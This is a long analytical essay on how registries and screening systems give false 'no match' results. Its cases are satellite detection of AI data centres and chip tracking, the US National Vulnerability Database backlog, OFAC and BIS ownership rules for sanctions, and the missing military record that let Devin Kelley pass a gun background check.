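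Satellite images can easily reveal the largest undeclared data centres, though *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asserts this of undeclared data centres in general. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, based on a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

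Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. At around 1,000 H100s the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and at 100 there may be nothing distinctive to see. Several of the thresholds that governments and researchers have chosen lie far below the limit:

| Threshold | Size in H100s |
|---|---|
| Monitoring under a treaty proposed in 2025 | 16 |
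| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | About 750 |
| EU notification, for a year-long training run at 40% of full speed | About 800 |
| Reliable detection by satellite | About 10,000 |
| US cluster reporting, 2023 to 2025 | About 100,000 |

The United States dropped the duty to report computing clusters, which was the easiest one to check from outside. A developer could train a model above the EU threshold in a building that satellite analysts would not pick out, so the Commission would have to learn of it from the developer or someone else who knew.

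The 10,000 figure has weaknesses, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The test could include only data centres that somebody had already identified. The figure also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s whose owners were deliberately hiding them. The software's limit depends on size and power, so a 10-megawatt building full of more efficient chips would hold more computing power than 10,000 H100s.

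Electricity records have a similar problem, because smaller AI data centres are harder to tell apart from other customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a grid operator could hardly miss. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that are around 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. At 0.1 megawatts, the load of about 100 H100s, an AI data centre would have to be distinguished from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

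Inspectors can therefore use high power demand to decide where to look, but not to determine what a site contains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the 16-chip threshold, proposes visits to sites with unexplained demand. This is practical for a few hundred sites but not for millions.

Public sources locate only part of the world's AI hardware, even when nobody is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to match 15% of about 20.2 million AI chips to particular data centres. Most of the other 85% are not secret, but went unmatched because the project looked only for large sites. Sales records identified the company that owned 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest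 and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a cluster that could exist unnoticed.

### Where chips differ from uranium

In some ways chips should be easier to track than nuclear material. Each chip has a unique number and, unlike a drum of uranium, can respond to a signed message. Production is also very concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. They think it is feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, but they expect the search for chips already in circulation to fail first as thresholds fall.

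The comparison with uranium no longer holds once the chips are in use. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, but training a forbidden model leaves no such residue. As Shavit points out, a harmful training run and a useful one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An IAEA inspector who finds an undeclared enrichment plant has found a violation, whereas an undeclared data centre may be doing ordinary work for a film studio.

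Nuclear material has to be physically moved to cross a border, but a customer in another country can use an AI chip remotely. Private companies own most AI chips and buy, rent and resell them for ordinary reasons, so an inspectorate would have to deal with far more owners than the IAEA does. It would also need a legal right to enter their buildings, which the IAEA has through agreements signed by governments. No comparable treaty exists for AI chips.

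The computing power needed for a given AI capability also falls as methods improve, so a threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same danger. Satellites still help at 10,000 H100s, but a limit that starts there could fall to 1,000, where they are mostly no help. By contrast, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough.

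Chips, however, fall behind newer ones within years, while hidden uranium stays usable almost indefinitely. Shavit expected this to make unregistered older chips gradually less important. That will hold for training frontier AI models, which takes ever more hardware, but an old cluster may still be enough to reproduce a capability that was at the frontier when its owner bought the chips.

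## What happened when vulnerability databases fell behind

Chip registries are still mostly proposals, so nobody knows what would happen if entries arrived faster than staff could process them, but software security has already had this problem. In early 2024, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which security programs consult for known flaws, almost stopped finishing its records. The NVD takes those records from another public list, so outsiders could measure how far behind it fell.

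### From a reported flaw to a clean scan

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the image server where a hospital stores its X-rays. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency that runs the NVD, describes what should happen next:

1. The researcher tells the vendor or another organisation that can issue *CVE numbers* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The issuer gives the flaw a number, which may carry the tag "Reserved" until the details are ready.
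2. The issuer publishes a record with a short description that names the vendor and the product. MITRE, a non-profit company, maintains the public list of these records, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it.
3. The NVD copies the record, usually within an hour.
4. An NVD analyst adds the type of weakness, a severity score if nobody has supplied one, and the affected products and versions. A colleague checks the work.
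5. The hospital's scanner compares the affected products with an inventory of the software that the hospital runs.

In step 4 the analyst writes the product names in a standard form that software can match. The name for version 6.11 of the Linux kernel, for example, combines "linux", "linux_kernel" and "6.11". Until the analyst has done this, a person could read the description and recognise the image server, but a scanner that searches the product field will find it empty. The scanner therefore won't report the flaw, even though the flaw is public and the hospital runs the faulty version.

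| Stage | What the public can see | Result of a scan that relies on NVD product names |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor knows | Nothing, or a "Reserved" number | No match |
| The vendor has fixed the flaw without saying so | A new version of the program | No match |
| The record is public but lacks product names | A description | No match |
| The NVD has completed the record | Description, score and product names | Match |

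Some scanners can avoid the problem in the third row. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* that many modern tools identify a program by its name in a package manager, a service from which programmers download ready-made code. Other databases use those names too. But this does not work for hardware or for software that no package manager distributes, which probably includes the hospital's image server.

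### How the backlog grew

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to a lapsed contract. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for step 4. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, which made it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024. CISA had also stopped its yearly payment, which had covered about half of the NVD's budget in 2023. A new contract began in May 2024, but the new team did not finish training until November.

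NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June and more kept arriving, so it needed to finish about 6,200 a month. The inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties would have finished only about 5,300. NIST never finished more than 5,000 in a month through the end of 2025, when more than 27,000 records were waiting.

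In April 2025 the CVE list itself nearly lost its funding. MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment. A later post on Energy Central described the funding as certain only until the following March. A lapse could have done more harm than the NVD's backlog, because if nobody issued CVE numbers, new vulnerabilities would have no records to mark as unfinished.

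NIST (2026) reports that submissions increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. (The public list has just over 18,000 records for 2020 and 48,171 for 2025, so NIST may mean that submissions rose *to* 263% of their 2020 level.) NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to complete every record. It now prioritizes flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical" software, such as programs that control access to data. Every other flaw still gets an entry, but NIST marks it "Not Scheduled". NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into that category. Users can email NIST to ask it to complete a particular record.

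The number of new flaws in 2026 soon exceeded forecasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites two forecasts from early in the year, one of 50,000 and one of 70,135. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At its 2025 pace, NIST would complete entries for fewer than half of those flaws.

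In August NIST asked the public how the NVD should change and how it should use AI and automation. The request contained 30 questions, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

CISA followed in September with a plan to improve CVE records. The plan, described in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026), covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. For content, it suggests measuring how many records meet set criteria and how often they need correcting, but it sets no targets or deadlines. Both measures cover only existing records, so CISA could score well on them even if many flaws had no record.

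### Whether the warning reaches the user

The "Not Scheduled" label discloses a gap that was previously unstated, but only to someone who opens the record. An engineer at the hospital who already knows the CVE number can look it up and see that NIST has no plans to complete the entry soon. The scanner searches by product name, which the record lacks, so it never retrieves the entry or its warning.

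A scanner could warn its users that it did not check thousands of recent records because they have no product names. This would be honest but hard to act on, because the warning would not identify which of the hospital's programs were affected. The scanner could also search the written descriptions, or the lists of affected products that suppliers attach to their own records. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, the NVD has included those lists in its data since June 2026. They should help, though the inspectors found that even large organisations struggled to write product names in NIST's format.

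Another database provides evidence that tools drop such markings. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, publishes security advisories and labels each one as reviewed or unreviewed. It automatically alerts projects that depend on a faulty package, but only for reviewed advisories. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, counted 14,588 reviewed and 197,609 unreviewed advisories in September 2023. At least 63,852 of the unreviewed ones had CVE numbers. Many unreviewed advisories may concern software that no GitHub project uses. For the rest, the label appears on the website, but developers who rely on alerts don't receive one.

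Rosso and colleagues tested scanners more directly by planting known flaws. They wrote 16 software inventories, some with missing or unusual product names, and ran each through seven scanners. In 13 of the tests, the scanners should have reported a particular flaw. Across the 91 runs of those tests, they missed it 42 times and gave a useful warning in only seven of the 42. A run counts as a success here even if the scanner found the flaw only after the researchers filled in an optional version field. One tool, snyk-cli, named every component it had skipped because it could not read the identifier. Another, FOSSA, displayed such components without checking them, so a user could easily assume it had checked them.

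These numbers do not measure how often scanners fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose awkward cases and some makers updated their tools after hearing the results. The tests also varied the customer's inventory but left the vulnerability databases unchanged. Still, the tests show that scanners often do not report what they could not check, which would hide NIST's label.

The problem can carry over into compliance reports. If the hospital's auditor asks for proof that the image server has no known flaws, and the hospital sends a scan with no findings, the auditor has no reason to check the NVD because nothing in the scan points to a problem. Rosso and colleagues observe that companies use these scanners to meet legal requirements but underestimate their limits. No study appears to have counted how many compliance reports mention unfinished records.

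NIST's own notices have not always been reliable either. The inspectors found that two figures on the NVD's dashboard were wrong from at least March to July 2025, which made the size of the backlog hard to judge. NIST's *CVE FAQs* describes the NVD as "tasked with analyzing each CVE", which is no longer the policy.

The NVD's "Deferred" label does not necessarily mean that a record lacks product names. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that 94,568 of 332,207 records (28%) were marked this way, and cautions that such flaws may still be dangerous. NIST introduced the label in 2025 for old records awaiting further work, many of which had probably had product names for years. NIST later moved those records to a category called "Modified After Enrichment".

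### How many flaws a scan could miss

The share of records with product names gives a rough idea of how many flaws a scanner could find if it relied on the NVD alone. It depends heavily on which records one counts. *VulCPE*, a study of errors in product matching, gives a reassuring figure for the whole database, while two others looked at recent records:

| Source | Records counted | Share completed or with product names |
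|---|---|---|
| *VulCPE* (2025) | The whole database | 93.55% |
| *From Description to Score* (2025) | 12,700 flaws received from February to mid-2024 | Under 10% |
| Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* | Flaws at 13 large US organisations since June 2026, as of 10 September | 71% |
| The same study | The same group, as of 28 October | 93% |

A scanner maker could have truthfully advertised the first figure in the same summer that the second applied. For a hospital that installs its updates, new flaws matter most because it has already fixed most of the old ones. Mosk's figures suggest that much of the gap closes within weeks for big vendors, whose products are likely to meet NIST's criteria for priority. A small vendor's customers may wait much longer.

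These shares measure missing data. Missed detections could be fewer, because a scanner may find the same flaw through another database, or the vendor may warn its customers directly. To count missed detections, researchers would have to scan a set of computers with known flaws twice, once with the product names and once without them.

The priority list should at least make the missing records less dangerous on average than the completed ones, whereas incident databases tend to be missing the worst cases. However, only flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities get the fastest treatment, within one business day. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), in data updated to October 2026, found only 0.41% of recent flaws on CISA's list. Half of those joined it more than 15 days after publication, and a quarter after more than 117 days. Until a flaw joins CISA's list,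 it can stay "Not Scheduled" while attackers are already using it, unless it falls into one of the other two priority categories.

NIST also missed that standard for some flaws before it became policy. The inspectors judged that NIST took too long, meaning more than one weekday, on 34% of the 226 flaws that joined CISA's list between February 2024 and December 2025 and still needed work.

To apply the category for government software, NIST has to know which programs federal agencies run. The security blogger Jericho (2026) doubts that even CISA has a complete list, since many organisations cannot list the components of their own software. If an agency's program is missing from whatever list NIST uses, NIST may treat its flaws as low priority.

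### Flaws with no record at all

"Not Scheduled" can only mark a flaw that somebody has published. Ayala and colleagues also examined 4,033 reports of flaws in open-source software, submitted to schemes that often offer a reward. Of these, 2,386 (59%) had no CVE number, though some of the flaws may have been too minor to need one. The researchers also found 47 flaws that had CVE numbers but were missing from the NVD. When they told MITRE, 12 of these were added immediately.

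Developers often fix a flaw before outsiders hear of it. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) traced 832 flaws in Java packages. Developers had fixed 361 of them (43%) silently, meaning that nothing in the change showed it concerned security. Among both silent and openly reported fixes with known dates, about 82% came out before the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

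Users seldom took advantage of this head start. Of 1,677 updates that Hasan and colleagues could date, 85% came after the NVD entry. That is unsurprising for silent fixes, since an unannounced security update looks like any other and a scan of the old version finds nothing wrong. Projects with automatic version updates adopted the fix after a median of about 10 days, compared with 111 days for those without. The projects with automatic updates may also be better run, so automation may not explain the whole difference. All 832 flaws in the study eventually received CVE numbers, so it can't show how many silently fixed flaws never receive one.

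Developers have a good reason to keep quiet about security fixes, since a public notice shows attackers where to look as well as prompting users to update. *Fixseeker* (2025), a study of how to detect silent fixes automatically, explains that disclosure guidelines advise developers not to mention security when they submit a fix. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

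Suppose there are 100 unfixed flaws and attackers know about two of them. Publishing all 100 would let users protect themselves against those two, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, but it would also reveal the other 98 to attackers before anyone could install a fix, so waiting is clearly better. This would be much less clear if attackers already knew about 50. The case for waiting also weakens once a fix is out, because attackers can look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and tools like Fixseeker show that software can help with this.

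AI has greatly increased the number of flaws in this waiting period. In spring 2026 Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search open-source software and privately reported the flaws it found to each project's maintainers. By 22 May, according to figures quoted on the security site Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. It knew of fixes for 97, of which 88 had a public record. Maintainers had fixed the other nine without releasing an advisory. About 1,500 reported flaws still had no known fix.

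Anthropic's public ledger lists an identifier for each report but hides the project's name until there is a fix. Readers can therefore tell roughly how many flaws are waiting to be fixed, but a project's users can't tell from the ledger whether it has one of them. Checking and fixing flaws takes people's time, and eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

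The ledger does not give an exact count of real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reports were duplicates. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found 202 fixed flaws and a larger number of withdrawn or duplicate reports.

Mosk offers some evidence that attackers were not using most of the flaws found with AI. He found that the large US organisations with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. This supports waiting for a fix, though only while attackers lack similarly powerful tools.

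### What caused the backlog, and what harm it did

NIST accepted the inspectors' recommendations but disputed their account. Its lawyers complained that the draft left out the surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI. The dates favour the inspectors' explanation for how the backlog began. Work almost stopped in the month the contract lapsed. Submissions rose by 32% over the whole of 2024, which would add to the backlog but would not stop work. *From Description to Score* also mentions a change of data format, which may have contributed.

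Growth in submissions is a better explanation than the contract lapse for why the backlog lasted. By March 2025 NIST was finishing records at roughly its old rate, but that was no longer enough to keep up. In *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024), a staff member described the team as "at capacity for what humans can do". Without the lapse, the NVD might have fallen behind a year or two later anyway. Nobody can confirm this, because the NVD never had the same growth with an uninterrupted contract.

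The harm the backlog did is even harder to show. A rise in break-ins after February 2024 might have happened because attackers improved for other reasons, and if there was no rise, users might have found substitutes for the NVD. The inspectors surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter about the NVD's problems, and 75% of those who replied said they now relied on the NVD less. People who sign such a letter are probably better at finding alternatives than a hospital with one IT engineer.

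Mosk could separate the effect of AI access from general trends by comparing firms that had access with firms that didn't. Researchers could make a similar comparison in the NVD between flaws published shortly before the lapse and flaws published shortly after it. The two groups should be about equally dangerous, but the second lacked product names because of a contract. If users took longer to fix the second group, the missing names would be a likely cause. Comparing priority flaws with "Not Scheduled" ones would be less informative, because NIST chooses priority flaws for their importance and users would probably fix them sooner anyway.

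The NVD's failure was also unusually easy to see. Anyone could compare it with the public CVE list and count the unfinished records. An office that receives AI incident reports in confidence could fall just as far behind without anyone outside being able to measure the backlog.

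## Sanctions screening and companies that are not on the list

NIST wanted the NVD to cover every published flaw but fell behind, whereas the US Treasury does not try to name every company its sanctions cover. A bank that searches the sanctions list for a customer and finds no match may therefore break the law by serving that customer, even if the list is up to date and has no errors.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of *blocked persons*, which can be people, companies or other organisations. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a blocked person, and generally may not do business with blocked persons. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is also blocked, even if it is not on the list, when blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or through other companies.

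### How the 50 Percent Rule works

Suppose one sanctioned person owns 30% of a shipping company and another owns 25%. Neither has a majority, but together they own 55%, so the company is blocked. The two owners need not know each other. OFAC adds up their shares even if it sanctioned them under different programmes, say one for Russia and one for drug trafficking.

The results are less obvious when companies own other companies. Suppose a sanctioned person owns half of company X, and X owns half of company Y. The person's economic share of Y is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). But X is blocked because the person owns half of it, so X's 50% stake in Y blocks Y as well.

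| Sanctioned person's holdings | Economic share of Y | Is Y blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of X, which owns 50% of Y | 25% | Yes |
| 40% of Y, and 50% of X, which owns another 10% of Y | 45% | Yes |
| 49% of X, which owns all of Y | 49% | No |

Multiplying percentages down the chain of ownership can give the wrong answer. A compliance officer has to start with the listed parties, mark every company in which they together hold half or more, treat the marked companies as blocked owners too, and repeat until no new company qualifies. Nobody has a complete table of who owns what. With one, a computer could find every company that the rule covers, and the absence of a match would reliably show that the rule did not cover a company.

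If a blocked person sets up a new company, the rule covers it immediately, whereas a full list would omit it until an official found it. The rule also saves the government the work of listing subsidiaries, but it shifts that work to thousands of banks, insurers and exporters, which have to research ownership, often for the same companies.

OFAC warns in general terms that its list is not exhaustive. But a search for company Y returns the same blank result as a search for a company with no sanctioned owners, so the person searching cannot tell from the result that Y has sanctioned owners.

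### What firms failed to notice

OFAC's settlements with firms that dealt with blocked persons show how these false clearances happen. Four of them involved different weaknesses in the search:

| Firm | Announced | Settlement | Why screening failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, a bank | February 2016 | $2,485,890 | Its customer system in Zimbabwe could not properly record who owned a company |
| Microsoft | April 2023 | $2,980,265.86 | It missed companies that listed persons owned, and listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese |
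| PURE, an insurer | December 2023 | $466,200 | Staff had not entered the owner's name in the system |
| IPI Partners, a private equity firm | December 2025 | $11,485,352 | It screened the names in the documents, and its lawyers looked at formal ownership |

IPI, a Chicago company, buys, builds and runs data centres. According to OFAC (2025), one of its funds accepted a $50 million commitment from Definition Services, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Definition belonged to a Delaware trust that held the US assets of Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch. A senior member of IPI's investment committee had visited Kerimov at his estate in Nice to discuss investments. OFAC added Kerimov to its list on 6 April 2018, eight days after Definition signed for the second half of the money.

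IPI then took several sensible steps. It asked outside lawyers whether it had to freeze Definition's account, and they said no because Kerimov did not formally own half of the company. It ran the other names in the documents through a well-known screening service, found no match, and obtained a written statement that Kerimov had no connection with Definition or its owners. OFAC counted 51 dealings with Definition between July 2018 and June 2022 that appeared to violate the sanctions.

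OFAC said that IPI had reason to know the assurances were wrong. The firm knew that Kerimov had originally funded the trust, and it was still dealing with his nephew, whom it knew as his investment representative. It had not told its lawyers about the nephew's role or the meeting in Nice. Like the name search, the lawyers' advice therefore did not take into account what IPI's own executive knew.

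IPI's case also shows that sanctions can apply even when the 50 Percent Rule does not. They cover any interest that a blocked person has in property, and OFAC looks at "underlying practical and economic realities" as well as formal ownership. Checking shareholdings may be enough for a simple company, but is much less likely to be enough for one held through a trust. OFAC did not consider IPI's conduct egregious. OFAC (2025) imposed the maximum penalty, about $216 million, on GVA Capital, a venture capital firm that had also managed money for Kerimov. It found that GVA had wilfully violated the sanctions, so the case is poor evidence of how OFAC would treat a firm that honestly relied on a search.

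PURE could have linked its customer to a sanctioned owner by using a form it already had. OFAC (2023) found that a Panamanian company insured by PURE had named Viktor Vekselberg as its sole shareholder on the form in 2010. PURE's system did not contain his name, so the insurer did not connect him with the company when OFAC sanctioned him in 2018. PURE collected premiums for another two years and found the problem only after a government inquiry in 2022.

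OFAC's *Enforcement Information for February 8, 2016* (2016) describes three customers of Barclays' Zimbabwean bank that were at least half owned by a state corporation on the sanctions list. Other US financial institutions noticed before Barclays did and, starting in October 2012, blocked four transfers involving one of these customers. Barclays investigated and confirmed the ownership, but it failed to enter the customer's details in its filter properly and processed three more payments, which other institutions also blocked. A better search was clearly possible, since other institutions had identified the ownership without Barclays' customer files.

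We cannot tell from these cases how often a careful firm misses a well-hidden owner. OFAC said in the Barclays case that it is especially likely to act when a firm deals directly with the blocked company, has records that show the ownership, or could have found it in public sources. Its settlements are therefore less likely to include cases in which the owner was hard to find, and they cannot include cases in which nobody ever found the owner.

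Microsoft came closest to testing for completeness. OFAC (2023) reports that after a review it had begun on its own initiative, the company went back through thousands of past transactions, researched who owned its customers and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence. There were 1,339 apparent violations over seven years, and the sales benefited more than 100 blocked persons. Some of those persons were on the list, and Microsoft had missed them for other reasons. In one case, its screening had rejected a listed company's subsidiary, and employees in Russia then placed the orders under a false name.

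Microsoft reported its violations voluntarily and paid about a quarter of the value of the sales. PURE, which did not report its own, paid about one and a half times the total of the premiums and the claim involved. Other factors also affected the two sums, but OFAC gives credit for disclosure. That credit gives firms some reason to look for violations, whereas California's deadline for reporting AI incidents gives them no such reason to look for incidents.

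### When a sanctioned owner gives up a stake

A sanctioned person who owns exactly half of a company could try to free it from sanctions by giving 1% to a cousin. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) warned firms about such transfers, in which the owner gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it. One blocked oligarch put his private jet in a trust for his wife but kept using the jet.

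The United States sanctioned Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, in December 2022. He had transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his children. OFAC added the company and the foundations to its sanctions list in June 2024. Before then, a search of the list for any of the five would have found no match, but OFAC had already concluded that Potanin kept an interest in the foundations and had stopped their money from moving through US financial institutions.

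The guidance gives seven warning signs:

- terms that make no commercial sense, such as a price far below market value
- a transfer to a relative or close associate
- a transfer with no clear purpose
- a needlessly complex structure in higher-risk jurisdictions
- the blocked person's continued involvement
- a transfer shortly before or after the sanctions
- evasive answers about the blocked person's role

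No sign is decisive, and the guidance does not have the force of law. The law firm Davis Polk objects that the guidance still suggests heavier duties for firms and erodes the "bright line" between owning a company and controlling it. Firms have good reason to want that line, because a compliance officer with an accurate share register can check whether a holding reaches 50%, but two careful officers could disagree about whether a gift to a cousin was genuine.

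A purely numerical test, though, would let a sanctioned owner keep control of a company by moving a small stake to somebody friendly. OFAC also limits the extra work by recommending the review only where a firm has information that a blocked person previously held an interest. A bank that sees only the current shareholders, and not the company's history, may not realise it should look for the warning signs.

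### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

Chip exporters also have to check the Entity List, which BIS uses to restrict sales to foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. For years, this list worked differently from OFAC's. Its restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too.

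The closed-world reading was legally correct, since the Entity List restrictions did not apply to an unlisted subsidiary. But a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it, and BIS would have to find and list each one.

BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. As published in the Federal Register (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, adding their shares together as OFAC does. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of company C, and C owns half of company D. Both C and D come under the restrictions, though neither is on the list.

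BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer contain every company subject to Entity List restrictions. Exporters had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a sale, and could be liable for a mistake even if they acted in good faith.

The rule also covered partial information. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of the buyer but could not find out how much, the exporter had to resolve the question, get a licence or qualify for an exception before shipping. The missing percentage therefore counted against the buyer, much as silence counts against the seller in Grossman's apple market. But this safeguard worked only if the exporter knew there was a listed owner.

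The rule applied for only six weeks. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS removed all of the rule's changes for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

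Suppose a chip seller has a buyer in Europe that is not on any list, and a listed Chinese company owns 60% of it. Whether the Entity List restrictions apply depends on the date:

| Date of sale | Do the restrictions cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| Before 29 September 2025 | No |
| 29 September to 9 November 2025 | Yes, though a temporary licence allowed some sales |
| 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 | No |
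| After that | Yes, unless BIS changes or suspends the rule again |

The same search could have given a correct clearance in August 2025, a false one in October and a correct one again in December, without any change to the list or the buyer. A seller who records "no match" should therefore also record the date and the rule in force. Even a correct clearance doesn't show whether the European company will pass the chips on to its listed Chinese parent, which the Entity List restricted on all three dates.

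During the suspension, sellers still have to check more than whether a buyer's name is on a list. The older standard relied on exporters to take care when dealing with a listed company's separate subsidiaries, and OFAC's 50 Percent Rule still applies if the buyer's owner is on the sanctions list.

Advanced AI chips also come under the remote-access rule of November 2026, which depends on where companies are headquartered, not on whether they are listed. A company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts towards the rule's computing threshold even if neither appears on any list. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule also applies to later transfers and changes of use, so checking customers once, before the first shipment, may not be enough.

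### Finding the owners

All these rules require ownership information, which can be hard to get. BIS noted in the Affiliates Rule that little of this information may be public when a listed company is privately held, and that ownership structures in some jurisdictions are opaque. Commercial services research ownership for their clients, but they rely partly on the same public records.

Small gaps in those records can have large effects, because a seller may need to find several shareholdings to tell whether a buyer is blocked. Suppose a service finds each shareholding 70% of the time. If two sanctioned owners with stakes of 30% and 25% together block a company, the service will find both stakes only 49% of the time (0.7²). For a chain with three links, the chance drops to 34% (0.7³). These figures assume that the gaps are independent. If the gaps are concentrated in a few secretive jurisdictions,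 the service will do better on average but may almost never trace a buyer whose owners are there.

The public version of an official ownership register may also leave out information a seller needs. Since August 2022, foreign companies that own land in the UK have had to join the Register of Overseas Entities and declare their *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control them. At first, the public could not see the register's information about trusts, so a company could comply fully without outsiders being able to tell who benefited from the property. Trusts also hid the owner in the IPI case, and a sanctioned person can choose whichever ownership structure reveals the least.

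The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state or tribal area still had to report, and they no longer had to include owners who were US persons. Definition Services, the company that invested in IPI's data centres, would have had to report only if it had registered in this way. A chip seller could not have searched the database anyway, because the law limited access to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions.

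## Inquiries into frauds and failed background checks

The Treasury cannot list a company it does not know about, but the US Air Force knew that a court-martial had convicted Devin Kelley, an airman, in November 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson. It also had two cards with his fingerprints, yet it never sent the fingerprints or the record of his conviction to the FBI. Five years later he killed 26 people in a Texas church with guns he had bought after passing the FBI's background check.

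### How Kelley's record went missing

Licensed American gun dealers check buyers through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. NICS searches three databases for a reason to refuse the sale, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. If the search finds nothing, the dealer gets the answer "proceed", which permits the sale.

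The databases depend on police forces and courts to send in records. Military investigators have to send a suspect's fingerprints once they have good grounds to believe that he committed a listed offence, and a final record once the case ends. The Pentagon's internal watchdog traced what happened to Kelley's in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force’s Failure to Submit* (2018). It found four missed chances to send the fingerprints and two to send the final record:

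| Date | Event | What the FBI should have received | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2011 | Detectives question Kelley about his stepson's injuries | Fingerprints | Took two sets and left both in the case file |
| 17 February 2012 | Base police question him about his wife's injuries | Fingerprints | Sent nothing, and later destroyed the records that might show whether anyone took prints |
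| 8 June 2012 | Detectives question him again | Fingerprints | Initialled a form saying that an agent had taken prints, though inspectors found no sign of them |
| 7 November 2012 | A court-martial convicts him and the base jail takes him in | Fingerprints and final record | Sent nothing |
| 14 December 2012 | Detectives receive the result of the trial | Final record | Certified that everything had gone to the FBI, and closed the case |

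The head of the detectives' office, who signed the last certificate, said he had assumed the agent on the case had sent the records. Supervisors had reviewed the case 15 times in 17 months, but they looked mainly at the electronic case system, and the fingerprint cards were in the paper file.

Kelley bought four guns between December 2014 and October 2017, and the background search returned "proceed" each time. For each purchase, he signed a form stating that he had no conviction for a crime that carried more than a year in prison, although his own conviction carried up to five and a half years. The form works like a nil return, and Kelley had a strong reason to lie on it.

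The FBI destroys most details of an approved check within 24 hours. If the Air Force had sent the conviction after the first sale, the FBI could have stopped the later sales, but it could not have found the name of the buyer in the first sale in its log, because only the dealer would still have had the form.

On 5 November 2017 Kelley took three of the guns to the First Baptist Church in Sutherland Springs, where he killed 26 people and wounded 22. Officials discovered the missing record within hours.

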